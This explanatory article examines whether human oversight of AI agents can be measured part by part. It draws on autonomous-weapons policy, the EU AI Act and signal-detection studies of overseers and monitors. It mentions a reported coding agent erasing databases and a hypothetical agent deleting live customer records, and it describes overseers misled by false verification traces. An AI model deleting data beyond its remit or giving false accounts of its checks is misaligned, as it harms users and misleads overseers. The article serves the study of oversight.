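# Can human oversight of AI agents be split into measurable parts?

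## What it means to oversee an AI agent and to split oversight into parts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through tools such as a browser, a file system or a database. Human oversight of an agent means watching it as it acts by itself and stepping in before it does harm. The person who supervises the agent while it is in use is the operator. Some laws already require such supervision. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that such rules assume oversight is feasible and don't specify what it looks like in practice.

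One proposal for filling that gap splits supervision into three parts, each with its own metric. The parts are the operator's understanding of the agent, the agent's predictability, and limits on its time, scope and permissions.

### From a goal to a tool call

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, shows that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. This matters for measurement because two teams can publish scores for "agents" when their systems differ in most of what a supervisor would care about.

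*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the language model from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. It also separates both from the environment in which the actions take effect and from the person or institution that delegates the task. The agent runs in a loop in which the model proposes a step, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose another. A tool call is a model output that triggers a tool to run.

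Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that creates duplicate customer records. The agent can edit the shop's code and has a password for the customer database. The model drafts a plan from the one-line goal: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, write a fix, run the tests, and delete the existing duplicates. It then carries out the plan through tool calls, such as a file search, an edit, a test run, and a database query. If the query returns four thousand duplicates, the next call may delete them.

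Whether that command reaches the live database or a harmless copy depends on how somebody configured the harness. The model's output could be identical in both cases, so besides knowing the model well, the developer has to supervise the whole system. The risk is real, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by a coding agent from the company Replit.

### Where a person can step in

A developer can intervene before the run, at the planning stage, during execution and at the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found oversight work at all four points. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews show what oversight can consist of but are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

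Before the run, the developer can write standing instructions, choose which systems the agent may access, and keep a deny list of actions it must never take. One interviewee used a deny list to specify what the agent should never delete. These controls depend on the developer anticipating the failure, and some interviewees kept the default settings.

When reviewing the plan, the developer can correct a misunderstanding while that still takes little work. But a plan that reads "remove duplicate records" does not show which records the eventual command will match. Zhu and Cai note more generally that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later call.

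During execution, every detail is available, but there are so many that an operator who sees hundreds of tool calls may miss the one that matters. The interviewed developers rarely watched their agents work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed.

They talked most about the result. They read the changed code and ran the tests, and several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These checks may be good enough for the bug fix itself, since a developer can undo a bad edit. But they can't restore customer records that the agent deleted an hour earlier, and the tests may well pass with those records missing.

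In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the approver to a gate and the watcher to a switch. The two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing, even when their screens look alike. If the developer goes to lunch, she is in the loop if the deletion waits for her, and on the loop if it goes ahead after thirty seconds in which she could have vetoed it.

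Baum and Laux also count boundaries that a person sets before the run as being on the loop, provided the person can inspect what happened and revise the boundaries. They conclude, contrary to ordinary usage, that someone who must click "approve" for every decision but does so without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. An overseer in their sense is prepared for the task and in a position to monitor the system, intervene, and so substantially reduce the risk.

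Coding agents commonly build the gate as a permission prompt, a request that the operator approve one specific action before the agent takes it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the user and the overseer the same person. The developer who wants her bug fixed quickly must also judge whether each step is safe, and after enough prompts people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, adds to the problem. Experimenters have studied it for decades in cockpits and clinics. One of the interviewed developers described something close to it when working with an unfamiliar code library: "I usually will have to trust the model." According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), review can decay in this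 way long before any visible failure, which is a reason to measure its quality without waiting for an accident.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It requires much less human attention during the run. If the shop's agent works in a sandbox with a copy of the database, a mistaken deletion takes a few minutes to fix. If the sandbox also contains the live password and a route to the live server, it no longer protects the live database.

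### Three parts, with a candidate metric for each

**Operator understanding** is what the operator knows about the agent's abilities, limits, current state and likely next actions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar list when it describes the mental model that a supervisor needs. A candidate metric is the share of questions the operator answers correctly when the run is paused at random moments. The questions would cover what the agent has just done, what it can reach and what it will probably do next. For the shop's developer, the most important question is whether the open connection leads to the live database, which she could get wrong even if she knew the code by heart.

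**Predictability** is how well someone can foresee an agent's successes, failures and actions. One candidate metric is consistency over repeated runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its errors are independent across runs, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten therefore has only about a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. The developer could run the clean-up eight times on fresh copies of the database and check whether every run left the genuine records alone.

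Consistent success is an imperfect measure of predictability, though. An agent that fails the same way every time would score zero, even though someone who had seen it fail twice could predict what it would do. The metric also measures only the agent. To learn what the developer can predict, a researcher would have to collect the developer's forecasts and compare them with what happened.

**Operational limits** are restrictions, fixed in advance, on an agent's running time, scope, permissions or spending. The developer might allow thirty minutes, read-only access to the customer table and no connection to outside servers. A candidate metric is the compliance score, which Lassiter and Bent take from Rabanser and colleagues. It is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a stated set of constraints. A score of 0.99 over a hundred tasks means that the agent broke at least one constraint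 in one task. The score does not measure severity, so overrunning by a minute counts the same as emptying a table. Rabanser and colleagues use a separate score for severity.

Compliance also reflects both the agent's conduct and the strength of the barrier, so a well-behaved agent with unlimited access can score perfectly. To test the barrier itself, somebody has to make the agent attempt the forbidden deletion and check whether the database blocks it.

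Three parts may not be enough. Richard and colleagues' account of effective supervision also includes time to intervene and a manageable workload. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds motivation, since an overseer who understands the system and has the power to stop it must still be willing to pay attention. A limit on the agent's pace could partly cover time and workload, but motivation does not fit naturally into any of the three parts.

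### Three tests for a successful split

The first test is whether **each part can be measured separately**. Measures of operator understanding are still limited. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competence with generative AI, found that the standardised tests do not cover several decisions that arise with tool-using agents, such as choosing the smallest set of permissions a task needs.

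The parts are also correlated. If the shop's agent is given read-only access, its behaviour towards the database becomes easier to predict and the developer needs to know less, so one change in the settings shifts all three scores. This need not defeat the proposal, because correlated quantities can still be measured separately, as height and weight are. It would be a more serious problem if the score for one part had no meaning until another part was settled. Richard and colleagues suspect a dependence of this kind. They argue that nobody can calibrate an operator's reliance on a system without a defined baseline for how the system performs.

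The second test is that **each score predicts whether harm is prevented**. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build this into their definition of human oversight and assess its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a quiz score is useful only if developers who score higher stop more bad deletions.

Researchers can check this with planted faults, which are errors or dangerous actions they insert to see whether an overseer catches them. The catch rate is the share of faulty or dangerous actions that the overseer stops or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that the overseer wrongly rejects. A study needs both, because a developer who rejects every action has a perfect catch rate but also keeps the agent from fixing the bug. Counting interventions, another metric in Lassiter and Bent's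 survey, measures how often a supervisor stepped in but not whether she was right to.

The third test is that **a known rule combines the scores**. Suppose the shop's arrangement scores 0.9 for understanding, 0.9 for predictability and 0.2 for limits. The average, 0.67, sounds tolerable, but the product, 0.16, and the minimum, 0.2, both sound alarming. The verdict depends on the rule, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

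One of the lists of components in weapons policy and law has an explicit rule for combining them. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) add up five scores, using weights they call illustrative, and compare the total with a threshold. They also show that the total can mislead. A system with perfect scores on four components and 0.60 on the operator's ability to override it totals 0.88. This clears a threshold of 0.875, although the reasoning behind that threshold requires an override score of about 0.93. They therefore require a check of each component as well as the total.

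Taking the minimum would avoid this problem, but it would ignore that strong limits can sometimes make up for weak understanding. A developer who barely understands an agent faces little risk if the agent runs in a tight sandbox with invented customers. A sound rule would have to state when limits are enough to compensate. It would also have to work in practice, where a developer who did well on the quiz with one agent may be supervising five.

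### Four views of the proposal

Supporters of splitting oversight say that each part can be measured, and that separate scores show where an arrangement is weak. Others would measure only how much harm the operator actually prevents. A third group thinks control comes from what happens before the agent acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and they rely heavily on rules that a person sets beforehand and revises after each run. A fourth group thinks control depends on who in an organisation has the authority, training and time to intervene, and on who must answer for the outcome.

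## The view that oversight can be measured part by part

Much of the case for splitting oversight into parts comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats, lawyers and engineers have spent more than a decade working out what human control consists of. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Its sensors compare the surroundings with a target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of tank, and a match triggers a strike. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The operator of an AI agent is in a similar position, since she sets a goal without choosing the individual tool calls. The stakes and the law are very different, so the weapons debate can provide ideas for supervising agents but not evidence that they work.

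### What "meaningful human control" consists of

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy. Its *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper for a UN meeting, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, is not in control.

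Critics objected that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out the elements of control, and it proposed four:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users can expect certain responses, failures are rare and safe, and users can understand how it works
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the weapon itself and the surroundings it will operate in
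- a person who judges and acts while the information is still fresh, and who can step in later if necessary
- a framework of accountability, which covers the commander and also the people who produce and maintain the technology

Article 36 puts predictability under the element on technology, but thinks it depends mainly on how the technology interacts with its surroundings. A weapon that recognises tanks perfectly on an empty plain may mistake tractors for tanks in a village. Article 36 concludes that, in equally complex environments, using a weapon over a larger area or for longer reduces control. People enter and leave the area after the commander has assessed it, and the commander's aims may change while the weapon is running. The comparison doesn't hold between different kinds of environment, because a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a few streets.

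The law of war gives a further reason to keep each run small. Commanders must judge whether each attack is lawful, but the law doesn't fix how large an attack can be. If a weapon could search a whole region for days, a commander might call all of its strikes one attack and judge them once. The campaign group Article 36 wants human control to be required partly to prevent one judgement from covering so many strikes. A similar problem arises for an agent's operator when a single approval of "remove duplicate records" covers four thousand deletions.

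Article 36 argues that each of its elements must pass a test of "sufficiency" before overall control can count as sufficient. It gives no value for any element and leaves states to work out what the tests should be.

### Why limits on time and area compensate for unpredictability

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) moves from the elements of control to the measures that a military can take. The report comes from a joint project of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It draws on studies of existing weapons and on a two-day workshop in 2019, where experts worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air.

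They sort the measures into three types. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict what it may target, where and for how long it operates, and how much force it can deliver. These controls also include fail-safes, which can switch the weapon off if it leaves its area. Controls on the environment keep civilians away with exclusion zones at sea or fences and warning signs on land. Controls through human-machine interaction let a trained person supervise the weapon and intervene.

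Armed forces already combine these measures. An air-defence system typically fires by itself only at predefined targets such as incoming missiles, while radio warnings keep civilian aircraft out of the area and a crew supervises. Landmines show the danger of relying on a single type of measure. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies depended on fences and signs. These failed to protect civilians, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Supervision also failed when US Patriot air-defence systems struck friendly forces twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Boulanin and colleagues attribute both incidents to operators not regaining their understanding of the situation in time.

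Their argument for limits on duration and area begins with the fact that engineers cannot foresee a system's behaviour in every situation. Better design and more testing reduce this unpredictability but never remove it. A commander can still reduce the number of unforeseen situations the weapon can encounter. A time limit compensates for unpredictability in this way, even if nobody understands the weapon any better.

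A simplified calculation makes the trade concrete. Suppose that civilians enter the area at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour, that the weapon covers *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, and that it wrongly strikes a fraction *q* of the civilians it encounters. The expected number of wrongful strikes is then

λ × *A* × *T* × *q*.

With λ = 0.01, *A* = 10, *T* = 1 and *q* = 0.05, the result is 0.005, or an average of one wrongful strike per two hundred missions. If the weapon is twice as error-prone, cutting the mission to thirty minutes keeps the expected harm the same.

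In real operations, civilians don't arrive at a steady rate, and an adversary who uses decoys can raise the error rate halfway through. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want weapons that run for a long time to also have narrower target profiles, smaller operating areas and fail-safes.

They also allow one type of control to make up for another. If an adversary jams the radio link, nobody can supervise the weapon, so its fail-safes and the restrictions on its targets have to provide more of the control. If missiles approach a ship too fast for human reactions, stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings can compensate for the supervisor's slowness.

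But Boulanin and colleagues rule out some trade-offs between types of control. They think weapons aimed at people probably need close human involvement in all circumstances, because a soldier may surrender at any moment and no setting fixed beforehand can account for that. They expect most foreseeable uses to require all three types of control, and they insist that decisions at the design stage cannot replace control at the point of use.

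### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The ICRC has since turned these ideas into proposals for binding law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, reissued that December. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Its examples of weapons this ban would probably cover include those that incorporate machine learning. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

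All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, duration, area and situations of use, and on the number of times they can strike. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.

This is stricter than the trade-off between predictability and limits in the 2020 report. The ICRC sees limits as a way to deal with the uncertainty that remains in a weapon that is already predictable enough, and holds that no time limit makes an unpredictable weapon acceptable. The calculation above helps to explain why, because without an estimate of *q*, the only way to work out how short a mission has to be is to assume that the weapon will strike every civilian it meets.

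The argument for such a minimum is weaker for software, because a developer can confine an unpredictable agent to a sandbox, while an army can rarely choose a harmless battlefield. But the ICRC's limit on the number of strikes may suit agents better than a time limit. An agent can delete four thousand records in a second, so a cap of fifty deletions protects the shop more than a cap of thirty minutes.

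Governments have moved slowly towards rules of this kind. In 2023 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked an expert group to draw up, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. More than 70 states supported the work on elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

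In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the elements and said they captured much of the group's discussions. An ICRC summary (2026) names two additions it still wants in any treaty. One is the ban on targeting people. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, which would exclude a civilian building that soldiers are using.

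The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority had initially backed negotiating a binding protocol, and that Russia rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the two accounts agree on the outcome.

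The expert group's work is somewhat encouraging for supporters of splitting oversight into parts, because states with opposed interests agreed on a list of elements. But the states have not agreed on any duty to meet those elements, let alone on how to measure compliance.

### From weapons to civilian AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains a comparable list for civilian systems, and this one is law. It covers high-risk AI systems, a category that depends largely on what people use the system for. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall into it, while the online shop's coding agent would not. Providers must build a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

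- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

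Article 14 covers what the system must let an overseer do, so a provider could comply fully even if the overseer at the company using the system never looks at the screen. Article 26 partly fills that gap by requiring the company to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act addresses predictability mainly through Article 15, which requires appropriate accuracy and robustness and makes providers state accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The Act thus divides oversight into parts and assigns them to different parties, though it doesn't require anyone to score an overseer's understanding.

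In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions an overseer must meet to be effective.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A recruiter has this power if she can reinstate an applicant the hiring agent rejected, but not if she only receives copies of the rejection letters. Epistemic access means that she can know the relevant facts, for instance that the agent gives unfairly low scores to foreign degrees. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or panic can take away. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so she must want to reduce the risk. A recruiter who only wants to clear the queue could meet the other conditions and still let every error through.

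Sterz and colleagues connect these conditions to moral responsibility. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If every condition is necessary, the scores can't be averaged, because excellent epistemic access can't make up for a complete lack of causal power. The conditions also come in degrees, since the overseer needs "sufficient" causal power and "suitable" epistemic access. Somebody would have to decide how much of each is enough, much as Article 36 found for its own elements.

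### How the lists fit the three parts

The table sorts the items in each list under operator understanding, predictability and operational limits. The last column holds what is left over.

| List | Operator understanding | Predictability | Operational limits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context; transparent technology | Predictable and reliable technology | Not a separate element; area and duration matter because they affect predictability | Timely judgement and intervention; accountability |
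| Boulanin and colleagues | User training; awareness of the situation | Not a separate type of control; the purpose of the controls is to reduce or offset unpredictability | Target type, area, duration, effects and fail-safes | Supervision and intervention; keeping civilians out of the area |
| ICRC | Understanding of the sensors, target profile and likely effects | Ban on weapons with effects that users cannot predict | Targets, area, duration, number of strikes and situations of use | Supervision, intervention and deactivation |
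| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Capacities and limitations; interpretation of output; awareness of automation bias | Only indirectly, through monitoring for unexpected performance | None fixed in advance | Power to override, reverse or stop |
| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access | Only indirectly, as something that makes epistemic access easier | Only indirectly, where the overseer can set them | Causal power during use; self-control; fitting intentions |

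Every list includes something like operator understanding. But only Article 36 and the ICRC make predictability a requirement in its own right, and only Boulanin and colleagues and the ICRC strongly emphasize limits fixed in advance.

All five lists include the power to intervene in time, but it fits none of the three parts. A developer could understand her agent well, find it highly predictable and set sensible limits, yet be unable to halt a deletion already under way. This gap in the three-part proposal only slightly weakens the broader idea of measuring oversight in parts. A supporter can add intervention as a fourth part and measure it directly, for example by the time between an alarm and a complete stop, and by whether the stop leaves the database usable. Accountability and fitting intentions are harder to add, because no comparable test exists for either.

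### What separate scores are supposed to achieve

Supporters claim that separate scores reveal which part of an arrangement is weak. Two military disasters illustrate this. Boulanin and colleagues trace the Patriot incidents to operators who were no longer engaged when the crisis came. They present the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft shot down by the warship USS Vincennes in 1988, as an example of the reverse problem, in which operators rely too little on an automated system's information. The two cases would look the same in a count of wrongful strikes, but the first calls for keeping a crew engaged through long quiet periods, while the second calls for helping it recognise when the system's information is right.

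Separate scores could also reveal weaknesses before any harm occurs. Serious accidents are rare, so it takes many uneventful runs to show that an arrangement is safe. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand causes serious harm, a company would need about 3,000 consecutive runs without any, since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> is roughly 0.05. It would have to start counting again after changing the model or its permissions. Checking the permissions takes an afternoon. Planting faults also shortens the wait, but it tests the overseer only against faults a researcher thought of.

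Proponents also claim that splitting oversight into parts makes it easier to audit, because different people control different parts at different times. Boulanin and colleagues assign some measures to the design of a weapon, others to its deployment and others to its use. Article 14 likewise distinguishes safeguards that the provider builds into the system from those it identifies for the deployer to put in place. An auditor can inspect an agent's database permissions without interviewing the operator, and can question the operator without access to the model. If an agent then deletes live records, the audit helps establish whether the vendor, the company or the developer left the weakness in place.

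This benefit seems real, but it depends on auditors checking how people use the parts in practice. A permissions file is weak evidence if the developer switches to an unrestricted account whenever the agent gets stuck.

The claim that separate scores allow thresholds has less behind it. Boulanin and colleagues report one numerical rule, from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke. It sets the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely at

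*N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1,

where *N*<sub>v</sub> is the number of vehicles, *N*<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the additional person is a safety officer. Two drones with one camera each would therefore need five people. Article 14 has a numerical rule of its own for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

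Both rules rely on counting people, which is easy, but don't establish how much those people have to understand. The reliability metrics that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton developed make it easier to set a threshold for predictability, but somebody still has to decide which score is good enough for each task. That decision depends partly on how much harm is acceptable, so better measurement alone cannot settle it.

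### Why the lists differ

People who study oversight divide it into different parts. Article 36 lists four elements, Boulanin and colleagues three types of measure, Article 14 five abilities, and Sterz and colleagues four conditions. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, lists four components. If oversight really had parts, one might expect these lists to match, so a critic can fairly suspect that each group has divided up a vague idea to suit its own interests.

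The best reply is that the lists cover different things. Boulanin and colleagues list what a military can do to keep control, Article 14 covers what a provider must make possible, and Sterz and colleagues list what has to be true of the overseer. In the online shop, read-only access is a measure someone can take, while the developer's knowledge of whether the connection is live is a fact about her. Both affect whether the agent deletes real records. A list of measures can leave out her knowledge without being wrong, as long as nobody presents it as a complete account of control.

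A drawback of this reply is that scores from different lists are not comparable, even where the labels match, and combining lists can lead to double counting. For example, Article 36 would credit a thirty-minute limit with making the system more predictable, and Boulanin and colleagues would count it as a control on the weapon's parameters, so an auditor who used both lists would reward the same setting twice.

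The disagreement about how the parts combine is more serious, because it can change the verdict on one and the same arrangement. Boulanin and colleagues let strong controls make up for weak ones. The ICRC allows this only once a weapon is predictable enough, and Sterz and colleagues require every condition. A supporter could reconcile most of this by setting a minimum for each part and allowing trade-offs only above it. In the terms of the earlier calculation, if *h* is the largest expected harm that anybody will tolerate, a weapon that meets every minimum may operate as long as

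*A* × *T* ≤ *h* / (λ × *q*).

Halving the error rate would then double the permitted area or duration. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a limit on the number of deletions, payments or other risky actions that rises as its measured error rate falls. None of the five lists contains such a formula. The formula would also be only as reliable as the estimate of *q*, which has to come from conditions close to those the agent will meet in use.

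## The view that only the result of oversight should be measured

Researchers disagree about what the parts of oversight are and how they combine. One way to avoid both disputes is to test only the result. A tester shows the overseer a mixture of faulty and sound actions, then counts how many faulty ones she stops and how many sound ones she lets pass. On this view, if the shop's developer stops nearly every dangerous deletion without holding up ordinary work, how well she would do on a quiz about the agent doesn't matter.

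Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare this approach with a checklist based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor using a checklist checks whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. A company could meet all these requirements even if its overseer never noticed a bad output. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and correctly override them. Measuring how busy overseers are would not replace this test, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows that people can run checks that could never have exposed the defect.

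### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how well a person or machine picks out a signal from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it for oversight because they consider reliable error detection crucial to reducing risk.

Each judgement has one of four results. If an action is faulty, rejecting it is a hit and approving it is a miss. If the action is sound, rejecting it is a false alarm and approving it is a correct rejection. The theory's last term is rather confusing, because the overseer approves the action and rejects only the idea that something is wrong with it. The hit rate is the same as the catch rate.

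To count hits, a tester has to know which actions are faulty. That is easy when an agent deletes a customer record but harder when it ranks job applicants. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who tests for unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness, and the same decision can be a hit by one standard and a false alarm by another.

The theory assumes that every action gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty actions look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the impressions overlap, because a legitimate deletion can look alarming and a disastrous one routine. In the simplest version, the impressions from sound and faulty actions form two bell curves of equal width. The overseer sets a threshold and rejects any action that looks more suspicious than that.

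Two numbers then describe her. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1, *z*(0.16) is about −1 and *z*(0.023) is about −2. An overseer with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell faulty actions from sound ones. An overseer with a positive *c* rejects an action only on strong evidence, while one with a negative *c* rejects readily.

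### Two overseers with the same sensitivity

Suppose Ana catches 84% of faults and rejects 16% of sound actions, while Ben catches 50% of faults and rejects 2.3% of sound actions.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −(1 − 1)/2 = 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 | −(0 − 2)/2 = 1 |

Ben misses half the faults, yet he distinguishes faulty from sound actions as well as Ana does. He could match her catch rate just by rejecting more readily, although he would then stop seven times as many sound actions as he does now. To make him less reluctant to reject, his employer might explain how much damage a missed deletion does, or let him send doubtful cases to a colleague. A course on the shop's code would not address that reluctance. To catch more faults without stopping more sound actions, Ana would have to get better at telling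 them apart, and a prompt that names the live database might help.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, doesn't show this and can mislead. If 10 of 1,000 actions are faulty, Ana is right 84% of the time and misses fewer than two faults, while Ben is right about 97% of the time but misses five. Someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time but misses all ten.

Which of them is the better overseer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 10 faults in 1,000 actions, Ana's mistakes do less harm overall only if a missed fault is more than about 40 times as harmful as a wrongly stopped action. That is plausible for deletions from the live database but not for edits that anyone can undo. Testing the result therefore still requires the value judgements that made it hard to set thresholds for the parts.

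*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors so that a test doesn't reward mere suspicion. The shop's test could include a legitimate deletion of thousands of expired login sessions.

Small tests also give unstable scores. If the developer catches all five planted faults, her hit rate is 1 and *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, and does the same for false alarms. With no false alarms in 20 sound actions, her corrected *d′* is about 3.4. If she had missed one of the five faults, it would be about 2.7.

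### What moves the threshold

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) measured the two quantities separately, although its overseers were language models. Five models checked an assistant's recommendations in 19 tasks, such as finding a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the models could always see the customer reviews that revealed the planted error. The researchers varied the trace, an account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made. For faulty recommendations, the most elaborate version of the trace listed the broken requirement as verified.

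The results below pool the five models in the version where the reviews did not show which restaurant they described.

| Trace | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the false verification | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

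Overseers given a confident account of thorough checking caught practically every error, but they also rejected more and more correct work. This was surprising, since such an account might be expected to make them less vigilant. A company that measured only accuracy might conclude that it needs a more capable overseer, but Chen and colleagues argue that the remedy for a shifted criterion is to change how much evidence the overseer demands.

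A simple change to the display, labeling each review with its restaurant's name, removed part of the problem. With the most elaborate trace, Qwen3-Next-80B, the model most prone to false alarms, rejected 96% of correct recommendations without the labels and 65% with them. Two Claude models were much less affected by the traces. Asking the overseers how confident they were would not have exposed the worst case, because Qwen's average confidence was 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one.

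The false alarms are clear evidence that the traces made some models readier to reject recommendations, but the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. The overseers missed about four of 285 faulty recommendations without a trace and none with a detailed one. If they had also missed four with the detailed trace, *d′* would have fallen from 2.4 to about 1.9. Since the decisive evidence was always on the screen, the study doesn't show whether a trace can hide a subtler error.

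A similar effect appears in people. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 participants to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant spotting a theme that was present, not catching an AI error. Participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, but neither their accuracy nor their *d′* differed significantly from that of people working alone. Another group used an AI tool to explore the evidence without getting a recommendation. Their threshold was roughly the same as that of people without AI, but they took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who saw only a recommendation.

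Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. They were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. But if the pattern holds for people overseeing AI agents, a developer could know her agent well and still approve its actions too readily because of how the interface presents them. A test with planted faults could reveal this problem, which a quiz about the agent would not measure.

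### How much the human contributes

Oversight can have a high catch rate even when the person contributes little. Suppose an AI monitor flags suspicious commands, and the developer rejects exactly the ones it flags. Together they may stop 95% of faults, but the monitor would stop just as many if it blocked those commands automatically.

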